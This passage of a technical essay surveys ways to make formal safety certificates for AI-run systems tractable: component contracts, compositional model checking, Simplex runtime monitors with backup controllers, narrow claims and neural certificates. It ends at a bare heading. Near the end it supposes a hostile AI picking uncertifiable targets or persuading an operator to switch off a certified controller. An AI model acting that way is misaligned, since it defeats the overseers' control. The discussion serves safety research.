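The proposer can still treat the pumps separately by assuming that pump 2 never degrades. As long as the assumption holds, the old certificate shows that pump 1's risk of failure is at most 0.0025. The probability that pump 2 ever degrades is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.0217, which a small certificate for pump 2 can confirm. Any failure of pump 1 happens either while the assumption holds or after it breaks, so pump 1's total risk is at most 0.0025 + 0.0217, or about 0.024.

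That bound is valid but 11 times too high. The exact risk, which is easy to calculate with only 16 joint states, is about 0.0022, barely more than without the shared drain. The bound is so high because it sets pump 1's probability of failure to 1 once pump 2 degrades. Pump 1 has usually finished by then, and if it is still running normally, its risk is only about 2 percent.

A better assumption replaces the yes or no with the expected time pump 2 spends degraded, which is 0.0217 hours. Each of those hours can raise the average of V for pump 1 by at most 0.0202 − 0.0025 = 0.0177, so the total risk is at most 0.0025 + 0.0217 × 0.0177, or about 0.0029. The checker still examines the two pumps separately, so most of the loss came from the crude assumption rather than from splitting up the problem.

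The same method works for the whole station of 30 pumps, arranged in a ring so that each pump, while degraded, disturbs the next one in the way just described. Raising V(degraded) to 0.122 and V(normal) to 0.00266 is enough to account for these disturbances. A degraded pump's value then falls by 0.022 on average over the next hour, which is more than the rise of up to 0.18 × 0.122 = 0.02196 that it causes in its neighbour's value. The risk of any failure is at most 8.0 percent, and the check is hardly longer than before.

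This works less well when pumps are more densely connected. Suppose each degraded pump disturbs k others, and each disturbance adds 0.18 to a pump's chance of degrading. The fall in one pump's value must then offset the rises in k others, which is possible only if 0.18k is below 1. The best bound of this form on the risk of any failure is 14 percent with three neighbours, 23 percent with four and 65 percent with five, although the true risk with five is still below 7 percent. The gap arises because the certificate must satisfy the inequality even when a degraded pump's five neighbours are all still running. This rarely happens, since most pumps finish in the first hour.

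To use that fact, the certificate would have to track combinations of pumps. A table for a group of six has 4⁶ = 4,096 entries, which is manageable, but a table for a group of 15 has about a billion.

### Contracts between components

Computer scientists call this way of splitting a proof assume-guarantee reasoning, and it dates from the early 1980s. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, which means that any system containing the component M and satisfying the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. Writing M₁ ‖ M₂ for two components running together, the basic rule is:

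if ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

If component M₁ satisfies property A in any surroundings, and component M₂ ensures property G whenever A holds, then the two together ensure G. If each component has a million states, their combination may have a trillion, but if an automaton with ten states can express A, each of the two checks covers at most ten million.

Components often depend on each other, and then the rule for combining their certificates needs more care. Suppose each of two valves copies the other's position. Valve 1 stays closed as long as valve 2 does, and vice versa. This doesn't prove that either valve stays closed, because both could be open.

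The argument works if there is a delay. Suppose both valves start closed and each copies the position the other had one second earlier. If both are closed now, both will be closed in a second, so by induction they stay closed for ever. A circular argument is sound if each guarantee at one moment relies only on assumptions about earlier moments. This kind of argument doesn't help prove that something will eventually happen. If each valve opens a second after the other has opened, both may stay closed for ever.

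Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build the delay into the definition of a contract. A component in state s with input i moves to state u(s, i) and shows the output v(s). Its certificate consists of a set of safe states φ, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, such that

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)), and φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

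A component's guarantee depends only on its present state, while the assumption about its present input affects only its next state. When several components are connected, a checker must also confirm that their guarantees, together with an assumption about outside inputs, imply each component's assumption. This check involves only the connections between components, not their internal states.

#### Contracts with probabilities

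Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) extended the rule to systems that combine chance with choice, where they saw "a distinct lack of practical progress". Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate the extended rule with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

- the sender has a collision with probability below 0.1;
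- if the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8;
- if the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Together, these show that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7, without anyone having to build the joint model. A program establishes the second claim by showing that no sequence of choices in the channel's model can keep the probability of a collision below 0.1 while bringing the probability of a broadcast below 0.8. This question involves two probabilities at once in one small model, and it can be certified in the way described earlier for several goals.

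The rule becomes less reliable when engineers don't know the exact failure rates. Mertens and colleagues show that it still works if the unknown probabilities may vary from step to step, depending on the full history, and the set of possibilities at each step is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The rule doesn't carry over straightforwardly if each state has one unknown rate that never changes, because a joint model then fixes a separate rate for each joint state. Pump 1's rate may then change whenever pump 2's state changes, so a proof that relied on a constant rate for pump 1 no longer covers what can happen. Engineers can safely allow the rates to vary, but this makes the bound looser.

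### Finding the assumptions

The method depends on finding a short assumption that is weak enough for one component to satisfy but strong enough to help the other. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried the method on large verification problems. They found that it offered no instant solutions and that success depended critically on constructing suitable simplified modules to stand in for a component's surroundings.

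*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes a framework that automates some of this work using L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from the answers to queries about it. L* produces a rough assumption, and a model checker tests whether it is enough for M₂ to ensure G. If it isn't, the model checker returns a run that the assumption should have excluded, and L* revises the assumption. Once the assumption is strong enough, the model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies it. If M₁ can violate it, the framework replays the violating run with M₂. If the run breaks G, the system has a real fault. Otherwise, L* relaxes the assumption to allow the run.

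*Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems Using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) adapted L* to learn the assumptions used in the probabilistic rule. People previously had to write these assumptions by hand.

In guaranteed-safe AI, the proposer would look for the assumptions and the checker would only have to confirm them, but even a good search may end with an assumption that is too long to check. For some versions of the rule, every true claim has an assumption that proves it, an advantage Mertens and colleagues mention for contracts in which the assumption is a probabilistic model. This doesn't show that a short assumption exists, because the component can serve as its own assumption, which saves no work.

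For components that learn from data, people may not even know what the contract should cover. Nobody can formally define what it means for a camera system to recognise every pedestrian. Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, has proposed inferring contracts from the requirement on the whole system. If a car needs 40 metres to stop, for instance, its camera system must detect anything in the lane by that distance, but its mistakes about parked cars on side streets may not matter. That would shorten the contract, though someone must still prove that the camera system fulfils it.

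### How much work decomposition has saved

Generating assumptions automatically made it possible to test the method systematically. For a set of systems and properties, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tried every way of dividing each system into two parts. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. They called the results discouraging. The divided method could verify a larger system than the ordinary method in only a few cases, and then only one that was a few sizes larger.

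The study is old, used systems without probabilities, and considered only divisions into two parts, whereas the summed certificate divides the station into 30. But it tested the method more fairly than a few favourable examples would, and its results concern parts that run at the same time, as the parts of a power grid do. Trying every division also becomes impractical as systems grow. Thirty pumps can be divided into two groups in about 537 million ways, so a proposer needs some insight into which pumps belong together.

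Results for probabilistic systems are more favourable. In a longer account of the probabilistic rule, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues report several large case studies, including some for which conventional verification was infeasible.

#### Parts that follow one another

The most impressive checking speeds are for systems whose parts run one after another. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a large model as a diagram of boxes connected by wires. Each box is a small Markov decision process with entrances and exits, and a run that leaves one box enters the next. For each way of controlling a box, the paper's program records the probability of getting from each entrance to each exit and the expected reward on the way. It then combines these numbers and can discard all other details of the box.

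In one test, a patrol has to carry out tasks in rooms, on floors, in buildings and across a neighbourhood. The program solved eight models, some of this kind and some of a second kind, in 6 to 130 seconds each on a laptop. The models had roughly 100 million to a billion states. Much of the saving came from solving identical parts only once. When the researchers disguised some copies, the program had to solve twice as many different parts and took twice as long.

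Dividing a model too finely can make it slower to solve than not dividing it at all. One set of models represented 50 batches of data packets and had about 250,000 states each. PRISM, a standard solver, took about a minute to solve each model whole. Treating each batch as one part cut this to between one and three seconds, but when the batches were divided into single states, the program ran past its 20-minute limit.

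A box with several exits is difficult because the best way to control it depends on what lies beyond each exit. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one controller reaches the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4, while another reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Neither controller is better in every setting, so the paper's program approximates the curve of best trade-offs for each box, with guaranteed bounds on both sides.

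One model, a grid of rooms with one-way doors, had 660 million states but only 14 kinds of box, with about 149,000 states between them. The ordinary method ran out of memory on it. The new program solved it in 58 seconds, using 58 points to describe all the curves. A proposer could supply such curves as a certificate, and the checker would have to examine only the 14 kinds of box.

With two-way doors, the results were reversed. The ordinary method solved a grid with 850,000 states in 19 seconds, but the new program had not finished after 15 minutes. Two-way doors give each room more exits, so the program must track trade-offs between more probabilities. They also let a process pass through the same room many times, which can magnify small errors. In an example from the paper, a box leads to the goal with a probability known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.009, and leads back to the start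 with probability 0.99. The process can return to the start many times, so its overall probability of reaching the goal lies between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, a range 100 times as wide as the box's.

These programs don't solve the problem of the 30 pumps. When parts run one after another, their numbers of states add up, so 30 parts with 1,000 states each have 30,000 states in total. When the parts run at the same time, the numbers multiply, giving 10⁹⁰ states. The 2023 paper doesn't cover this second case, and suggests that a program would have to record much more about each part to handle it.

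#### Dividing a task into stages

Dividing a task into successive stages can nevertheless make a proof possible when the whole task can't be certified at once. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, tested this on an agent that has to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbs every step. They trained neural networks to control the agent and to supply the certificates. They could not prove any success rate for the whole journey at once. They then tried to certify shorter journeys between rooms, with a limit of four hours for each, and found a three-stage route with proven success rates of at least 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent. Multiplying these gives a proven success rate of at least 33 percent for the whole journey.

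Multiplying the stages' bounds doesn't assume that the stages are independent. Each stage's certificate covers every position in the region where the previous stage may end, so its bound holds however the agent got there. The method couldn't certify one stage of the simplest route, through the bottom right room, so a division that a person might have chosen didn't work.

A proven success rate of 33 percent is far below what a safety specification would require. The guarantee also weakens as stages are added. Ten stages with proven success rates of 75 percent each give an overall guarantee of less than 6 percent. To keep the total risk below one in ten thousand over 100 stages, the proven risk bound for each stage must be about one in a million.

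### Slack in continuous systems

An electricity grid has generators whose speeds vary continuously and affect one another all the time. For such systems, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its resting point and shrinks over time unless something disturbs it. The height of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction is a rough analogy. For a system in state x with an outside input a, the condition that Capucci and Myers use amounts to

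rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x)),

where α limits how much the input can push φ up and κ is the rate at which φ falls by itself. Capucci and Myers prove how to combine such functions when the output of one system is the input of another. Each connection uses up some of the natural decay, which they call slack. The slacks add up, and the total must leave some decay over.

Two generators make this concrete. Suppose each function decays at a rate equal to its own value but rises at g times the value of the other. Adding the two conditions gives

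rate of change of (φ₁ + φ₂) ≤ −(1 − g)(φ₁ + φ₂),

so the pair settles down if g is below 1. If 30 generators each affect only two neighbours, with g = 0.05, the total disturbance is 0.10 and the proof has plenty of room. If each affects all 29 others equally strongly, it is 1.45 and the proof fails, even though every connection is as weak as before. The pumps had to meet the same kind of condition when 0.18k had to stay below 1.

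The grid may be stable even if a proof of this kind fails. For example, some disturbances may cancel out, but the sum counts them all as pushing in the same direction. Capucci and Myers give the mathematical rules and an example with two systems in sequence. They leave practical tools and an extension to supermartingale certificates for future work.

### Building the world model out of parts

Dalrymple doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He and Owen Lynch have described the problem of designing a framework for assembling world models from components. Dalrymple calls this problem "the hard part" and would work on it first.

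The May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* makes this one of the programme's main bets. Engineers use many specialised languages to describe systems, such as differential equations for power flows and Markov processes for random breakdowns. The programme aims to create a common foundation on which people and AI systems can combine models written in all of these languages. It aims to base this on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, and to produce a library of results about when certificates can be combined. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most modern databases.

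Such a framework would make certificates easier to produce and check in several ways. A team could write and check the model of a transformer once and use it in many grids. The plan also includes incremental checking, so a program wouldn't have to recheck everything when new facts arrive. The programme also funds Capucci and Myers, whose mathematics covers coarse models as well as connected ones, so a proposer could simplify each part before combining the results.

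A model built from parts can't always be proved safe one part at a time. A diagram of 30 pumps can fit on a page even if every pump disturbs every other, and then the sum of the pumps' separate certificates would fail as a certificate for the whole system. The hardness results for compactly described models apply even when each variable depends on only six others. A common language makes the connections between parts explicit, so a proposer can see where it might divide the proof, but whether the division works depends on how strong those connections are.

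Engineers can influence how strongly components affect each other, because they design many of the connections. A fuse limits how much one circuit can affect another. A check valve in the shared drain would stop pump 2 from disturbing pump 1, so the summed certificate would work again without a clever assumption. Existing systems without such barriers are harder to certify this way. In a living cell, for example, thousands of kinds of molecule mix in the same fluid, and no designer has limited how they interact.

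### Plans that use several components at once

A controller can make one component's risk depend on another's even when the two have no physical connection. Suppose an AI monitors all 30 separate pumps and, whenever any pump is degraded, runs every normal pump fast to empty the tanks before anything worse happens. Running fast raises a pump's chance of degrading from 0.02 to 0.10 an hour, so each pump's risk depends on the state of the 29 others.

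The simplest remedy is to certify each pump for both speeds, however the AI chooses between them. That requires V(normal) = 0.011, as in the example with the operator's button, and raises the bound on the station's risk from 7.5 to 33 percent. The true risk is only about 7 percent, because most pumps have finished before any order to run fast arrives. If the limit were 10 percent, the checker would reject a safe plan. A tighter proof would have to account for when the AI gives the order, and therefore for all the pumps together.

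A capable AI is likely to propose many safe plans that contracts on individual components would forbid, since coordinating components is one of the main ways it could do better than separate controllers. For example, if 100 batteries share a transformer that can carry 3,000 kilowatts, contracts that limit each battery to 30 kilowatts protect the transformer without any coordination. But they also forbid charging 60 batteries at 50 kilowatts while the other 40 are idle, even though the total is exactly 3,000 kilowatts.

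Here the designers can replace the separate limits with a limit on total power. The checker then adds up 100 numbers before approving a plan, which takes almost no time, and the AI can divide the power in any way that stays within the limit. This works because the designers know in advance that the batteries affect one another through the transformer, and one number describes that effect. If the batteries also heat a shared room, the contract needs a limit on heat as well. If the heat at one battery depends on which of its neighbours are charging, a single total is no longer enough.

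## Narrower models, narrower claims and shorter time spans

Batteries that heat their neighbours are hard to certify separately, but engineers can make the proof easier in other ways. They can use only kinds of model that a computer can solve exactly, though these may leave out important behaviour. They can prove a weaker claim, which leaves some harms uncovered. They can also approve the controller for only a few seconds at a time, but must then renew the approval often.

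### Models that a computer can solve exactly

The simplest case is a model with few enough states to list. With S states, A choices in each state and B possible next states after each choice, checking a table of values takes S × A × B multiplications. This works well for on-off devices but badly for measured quantities. A model that records position, speed and temperature at 100 levels each has a million states, and each further quantity recorded this way multiplies that number by 100.

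ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how large such tables can get. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, report that its lookup table, derived from a partially observable Markov decision process, took up hundreds of gigabytes even though it was designed for only two aircraft. To make the system practical, researchers thinned out the table and compressed it into neural networks, which only approximate it.

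Some models with far too many joint states still have exact answers because each variable depends directly on few others. Suppose 30 pumps stand in a row, and the state of each depends only on the pump to its left. A program can work along the row with a table for two neighbouring pumps at a time. Each table has 16 entries, so the calculation takes about 30 × 16 = 480 steps instead of 4³⁰. In general, the cost is about

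n × kʷ⁺¹

for n variables with k values each. Here w + 1 is the largest number of variables that the program has to consider together when it works in the best possible order, and w is called the network's treewidth. A row has treewidth 1. A square grid of 30 by 30 pumps has treewidth 30, and a table for 31 pumps has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

Modelling a longer time span also adds connections. If each pump's next state depends on its own present state and its left neighbour's, a day of hourly steps turns the row into a grid of pumps and hours. An exact calculation then needs tables with about 10¹⁵ entries, compared with about a thousand for a three-hour span.

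A probabilistic circuit is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, used in place of a network. A program can find the probability of any set of observations by running through the circuit once, which takes about as many steps as the circuit has connections. In 2010 Ole Mengshoel and colleagues described a circuit they had built from a Bayesian network of about 500 variables to diagnose faults in a NASA electrical power testbed in real time. However, some networks have no known circuit of manageable size. If an untrusted proposer builds the circuit, the checker also has to confirm that the circuit gives the same probabilities as the network.

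The largest models with workable proofs are linear ones, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values. For n variables, this can be written x(t + 1) = A·x(t), where A is an n × n table of weights. To prove that one temperature stays below a limit for h steps, a program can trace how that temperature depends on the starting values. This takes about h × z multiplications, where z is the number of nonzero weights in A. Linear programming then finds the worst permitted starting values. In a block of metal divided into a billion cells, each cell's next temperature depends only on its own present temperature and those of its six neighbours, so only about seven billion of the 10¹⁸ weights in A are nonzero.

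In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2018), Bak, Tran and Johnson used savings of this kind to analyse a model with a billion variables, though they call this an extreme case that needs enough structure. Their method checks safety at separate moments and relies on numerical simulation, so a strict certificate would also need bounds on rounding errors and on what happens between those moments. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) presents a method that also covers the time between moments and handles tens of thousands of variables with a modest loss of accuracy.

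Linear models are usually accurate only near normal operation. When a circuit breaker trips, the model's weights change immediately, and 30 breakers allow about a billion different sets of weights. The proof has to cover all of them or show that no breaker will trip.

### Claims that need less of the model

Consider a robot that must never leave a yard. Its top speed is 2 metres a second, it brakes by at least 1 metre a second every second, and it reacts within 0.1 seconds. It therefore needs at most

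2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.2 metres

to stop, and a program that brakes whenever the boundary is 2.2 metres away or less will keep it inside. The proof uses three facts about the robot and none about the people in the yard, the robot's errand or the AI that steers it. A proof that the robot harms nobody would have to cover where people walk, what the robot carries and what it might knock over.

Dalrymple and colleagues count several narrow claims among the easiest early targets. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. If a chip must stop after 1,000 hours, the model has to cover a clock, a counter, a switch and the ways someone might tamper with them, but not the software the chip runs. Skalse's example of an AI that never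 communicates outside a trusted channel is similar, because the proof has to cover every path out of the machine but can leave out what the data mean.

There is no such shortcut for the claim "This chatbot never gives harmful advice." Advice to take two tablets may help one person and poison another, so the model would need facts about each reader. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what an AI believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

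Narrow claims take less work to prove because they are proxies for what people want. For example, a robot proven to stay inside a yard could still run over a child there. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once an AI optimises against it. Someone therefore has to judge whether the narrow claim rules out enough harm, because the certificate doesn't show this.

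For a self-driving car, they suggest two specifications. The car must follow a full set of driving rules in situations that its model covers and a smaller set of core rules everywhere else, so the safety claim is narrower where the model is less reliable.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes defining safety as a set of conditions to avoid, separately from the task. This suits electricity grids, where voltages and cable temperatures have agreed limits, and supply chains, where a rule might forbid a hospital's stock of a drug from falling below a week's supply. Ammann also lists research and development processes as suitable, but thinks natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

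AI agents that manage computer systems fall somewhere between a grid and a chatbot. A checker might prove that a command deletes only one database, but it can't easily prove that the owner wanted that one deleted. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Run-time shields, which override a controller's unsafe actions as it works, usually enforce formal limits on a system's state. The paper's method instead looks for mistakes of meaning in changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, and its assurance about such mistakes "remains probabilistic".

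### Checking only whether a backup can recover

An AI's action may be approved for the next second and still leave a car in a position where a crash is unavoidable. Engineers have long used the Simplex architecture to prevent this. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler backup controller, verified in advance, can take over. A small trusted program, the decision module, switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover.

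Ammann recommends a variant called black-box Simplex, in which the advanced controller needs checking only for whether the system remains recoverable. In the version that Mehmood and colleagues describe, even the backup controller may be faulty. Each step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as with the car parked at the roadside.
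3. The decision module works through the plan in the world model. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is safe and the system would stay safe for ever by repeating the last command.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, it carries out the next command of the plan already in storage.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres a second and needs 25 metres to stop. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, in which the car covers 4 metres. At 30 metres from the wall, the AI proposes driving on. The plan "drive on for one step, then brake" would start braking at 26 metres, so the module accepts it. At the next step, the AI again proposes driving on, but braking would then start at only 22 metres. The module rejects this plan and follows the stored one, which brakes at 26 metres, so the car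 stops a metre from the wall without anyone having to predict what the AI would do later.

At 22 metres, no plan would have worked. The module must therefore have a safe plan before danger appears. Mehmood and colleagues assume that the system starts with one stored. From then on, the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after one step is carried out. By induction, the system always has a safe plan to follow. The proof assumes that the decision module is correct and the model is accurate, but it assumes nothing about either controller.

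Ammann writes that the advanced controller needs checking over at least two time steps. But in the black-box version, the module has to check the whole plan through to its safe end, which for the car means two and a half seconds of braking. The classic version can check only one step ahead because engineers have already worked out which states the backup can recover from.

#### Robots and aircraft

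Mehmood and colleagues tested their design in simulation. Twelve robots crossed a circle at the same time, and the decision module rejected the advanced controller's proposals ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, when the minimum allowed distance was 1.7. In a test with seven robots, the researchers also allowed for sensor errors or outside disturbances. A laptop took about two milliseconds to calculate everywhere those robots might go, largely because their dynamics were linear.

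The other test used detailed models of F-16 aircraft, with the neural networks from ACAS Xu as the backup. When three aircraft flew towards the same point, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet. With 15 aircraft, described by 240 variables, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

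This result is weaker than it looks because the module followed one predicted path for each aircraft and allowed for no disturbances. A slight gust could have removed the last half foot of margin. The limit left some room, since a near miss officially means less than 500 feet, but nobody proved that the room was enough. According to the paper, computing every state that a large nonlinear system might reach is currently intractable.

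In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried the classic version on a real robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. For each candidate backup controller, a laptop took about 100 minutes to work out which states the controller could recover from. Checks during driving took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available for each control step. The model used in the advance computation had only two state variables, the robot's distance from the path and its heading, together with the path's curvature. The advance computation grows quickly as engineers add variables.

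To provoke failures, the researchers made the advanced controller steer the wrong way. In 4,000 simulated runs that matched the model exactly, predicting one step ahead always kept the robot within its limit. On the real robot, one-step prediction let it stray as far as 11.44 metres, and only a 15-step prediction, covering three quarters of a second, kept it within a metre in every configuration. Jäger and colleagues blame effects that their model leaves out. They found the 15 steps by trial and error, so the longer prediction is a sensible but unproven margin. They suggest adding wheel slip and delays to the model, which would presumably make the work done in advance take longer.

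Simplex also needs a safe state that the backup controller can reach. Cars can stop, and aircraft can circle while people decide what to do. But once an AI has sent a message or somebody has released a pathogen, no backup controller can undo the action. For such actions, the proof has to cover the consequences for as long as they last, even if the action itself takes a second.

### Short checks and accumulating errors

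Checking only the near future takes less work mainly because the check follows one path instead of covering every possible state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) give a simple estimate of the difference in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. Suppose each of d variables runs from 0 to 1, L is an upper limit on how fast the certificate's value can change, and c is the precision required. Covering every possible state takes about (L/c)ᵈ points, while following one path takes about L/c. With six variables and an L/c of 100, that is a trillion points for every state and a hundred for one path. In practice the exact path is unknown, so the check has to cover a cone of possible futures that widens with time.

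Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables. For one certificate, a full check hadn't finished after two hours. The monitor's checks during flight looked up to 20 seconds ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds a step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control steps. Another certificate was known to be faulty. The monitor found a fault in only 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A certificate that is wrong somewhere may therefore still be valid along the path the satellite takes. The researchers caution that checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, where a backup may also act too late.

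Renewing approval frequently doesn't stop errors in the model from adding up. By the 2024 paper's bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, if the chance of error is 0.0001 a step, even a perfect proof over 10,000 steps may guarantee only about a 37 percent chance of staying safe. At one step an hour, 10,000 steps last almost 14 months, but at the robot's 20 steps a second they take eight minutes and 20 seconds. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that.

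If engineers split the 10,000 steps into 100 approvals of 100 steps each, confidence in each approval is 99 percent, but confidence across all 100 is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Renewing approvals helps only if someone uses the renewals to catch errors. Each new check starts from a fresh measurement rather than an old prediction, and a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the monitor catches nine out of ten model errors in time for a backup to take over safely, the remaining error rate is 0.00001 per step, and confidence over 10,000 steps rises to about 90 percent.

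### Whether many narrow applications add up

Critics object that these restrictions leave only what engineers can already verify. Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates present guaranteed-safe AI as "suited for well-understood closed domains" when they discuss whether it is feasible, but as an answer to the need for rigorous guarantees on AI when they argue that it matters. Ammann's examples of current or near-future uses include passenger aviation and railways, where engineers were verifying software long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. Simplex is also established engineering. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical measure for systems with learned parts, because complete verification of realistic ones "remains out of reach".

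Ammann replies that each application may be narrow, but the process for producing them is general. If AI helps people write models and specifications for grids, water supplies, transport and computer hardware, many separate guarantees could cover a large part of what society depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues expect location limits, remote off-switches and verified sensors to be useful even if their most ambitious plans fail. One commenter welcomed more secure software but said it isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another answered that AI companies need secure software to stop hostile states from stealing their most powerful models.

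How much protection narrow guarantees give depends on where the danger comes from. If accidents happen at random and 90 percent of them involve systems that engineers could certify, certificates could prevent up to 90 percent. But a human attacker or a hostile AI can choose its target, and will look for a system that engineers can't certify. A certified grid controller can't overload a cable, but an AI could still persuade an operator to switch the controller off. Separate certificates also don't cover how the certified systems affect one another unless somebody proves contracts between them.

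Ammann's reply is therefore stronger for accidents and for protecting infrastructure than for keeping a highly capable AI under control. Simplex, like a table of values certified in advance, lets such an AI's owners replace it without repeating the analysis. But Simplex works only where a backup can correct what goes wrong, which excludes much of what people now ask AI to do, such as giving advice.

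## Certificates represented by neural networks

Coarser models, separate components and narrower claims all make the problem smaller. Another approach is to keep the problem the same size and compress the certificate. If a system has six continuous variables, no table can list V for every state, but a neural network with about 4,000 parameters can calculate V at any state and fits in a 16-kilobyte file.

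In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recommends such neural certificates for systems like a power grid run by a neural network, where a conventional proof may be infeasible. She thinks nobody could write the certificate by hand, but a computer can learn it from examples. She describes it as a compact object whose validity "can be checked far more cheaply than it can be found".

### Three kinds of certificate for continuous states

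The simplest kind is the Lyapunov function, the measure of distance from a resting point used above for two generators. For a system that moves according to dx/dt = f(x), V must be 0 at the resting point, and at every other state in the region it must satisfy

V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

The second expression is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If both conditions hold, a system that starts close enough to its resting point stays in the region and settles at that point.

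One of the test systems that Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) used in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* has two variables:

dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y.

The function V = x² + cy², where c is a positive number, changes at the rate 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy². With c = 2,500, a few lines of algebra show that this rate is negative at all of the infinitely many states within a distance of 100 from the origin, except the origin itself. If y is at most 1, neither term is positive, and both are zero only at the origin. If y is above 1, then y − 1 is at most y²/4, because (y − 2)² can't be negative. Since x² is below 10,000, the first term is less than 5,000y². The second term is −5,000y², so the sum is negative.

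A barrier function is at most 0 at every state where a system may start, is above 0 at every bad state, and never rises as the system moves, so the system can't reach a bad state. If the example system starts within a distance of 1 from the origin, V is at most 2,500 at the start and can't rise. V − 2,500 is therefore a barrier function that proves x never exceeds 50.

For random systems, a reach-avoid supermartingale V proves that the system will probably reach a goal without causing harm on the way. As in the pump's certificate, V is never negative and is at least 1 in bad states. V must also fall on average by at least some fixed amount ε per step from every state outside the goal where V is below 1. If V starts at 0.1, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.9. The steady fall replaces the ranks that the pump's certificate needed. With ε = 0.001, a run takes at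 most 100 steps on average to reach either the goal or a state where V is at least 1, so a controller can't delay reaching the goal indefinitely.

### Training, counterexample, retraining

Abate and colleagues obtain V from a small network whose neurons square their inputs. Two such neurons are enough to represent x² + cy². Their program picks random states in the region and adjusts the network's weights until both Lyapunov conditions hold at all of them. It then passes the network to an SMT solver, which decides whether formulas containing arithmetic have a solution. The solver searches the region for a state that breaks either condition. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and trains the network again. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate.

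To illustrate the loop, suppose c is the only adjustable weight and training stops at c = 1. The solver returns the state x = 10, y = 2, where V rises at a rate of 192. Correcting this requires c above 25, so the next round might stop at 26. The solver then returns x = 50, y = 2, where V rises at a rate of 4,792, and c must go above 625. Once c reaches 2,500, the solver finds no more counterexamples. The real network had four adjustable weights and passed in the third round, after two counterexamples.

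A single new sample may correct the network only nearby, and the solver then returns a long series of counterexamples close together. The researchers therefore added 20 random points around each counterexample. The loop is still not guaranteed to finish, and they stopped it after 100 rounds.

In guaranteed-safe AI, the proposer would do the sampling and training, and nobody would need to trust either. The checker would only repeat the last search for a counterexample. Abate (2025) describes a similar division of labour for random systems in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. Training needs only samples of the system's behaviour, but the final check uses full knowledge of the model. If the model is available only as a simulation that can be run but not analysed, a network can still learn from it, but a solver can't prove the result valid.

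### Checking every state in a region

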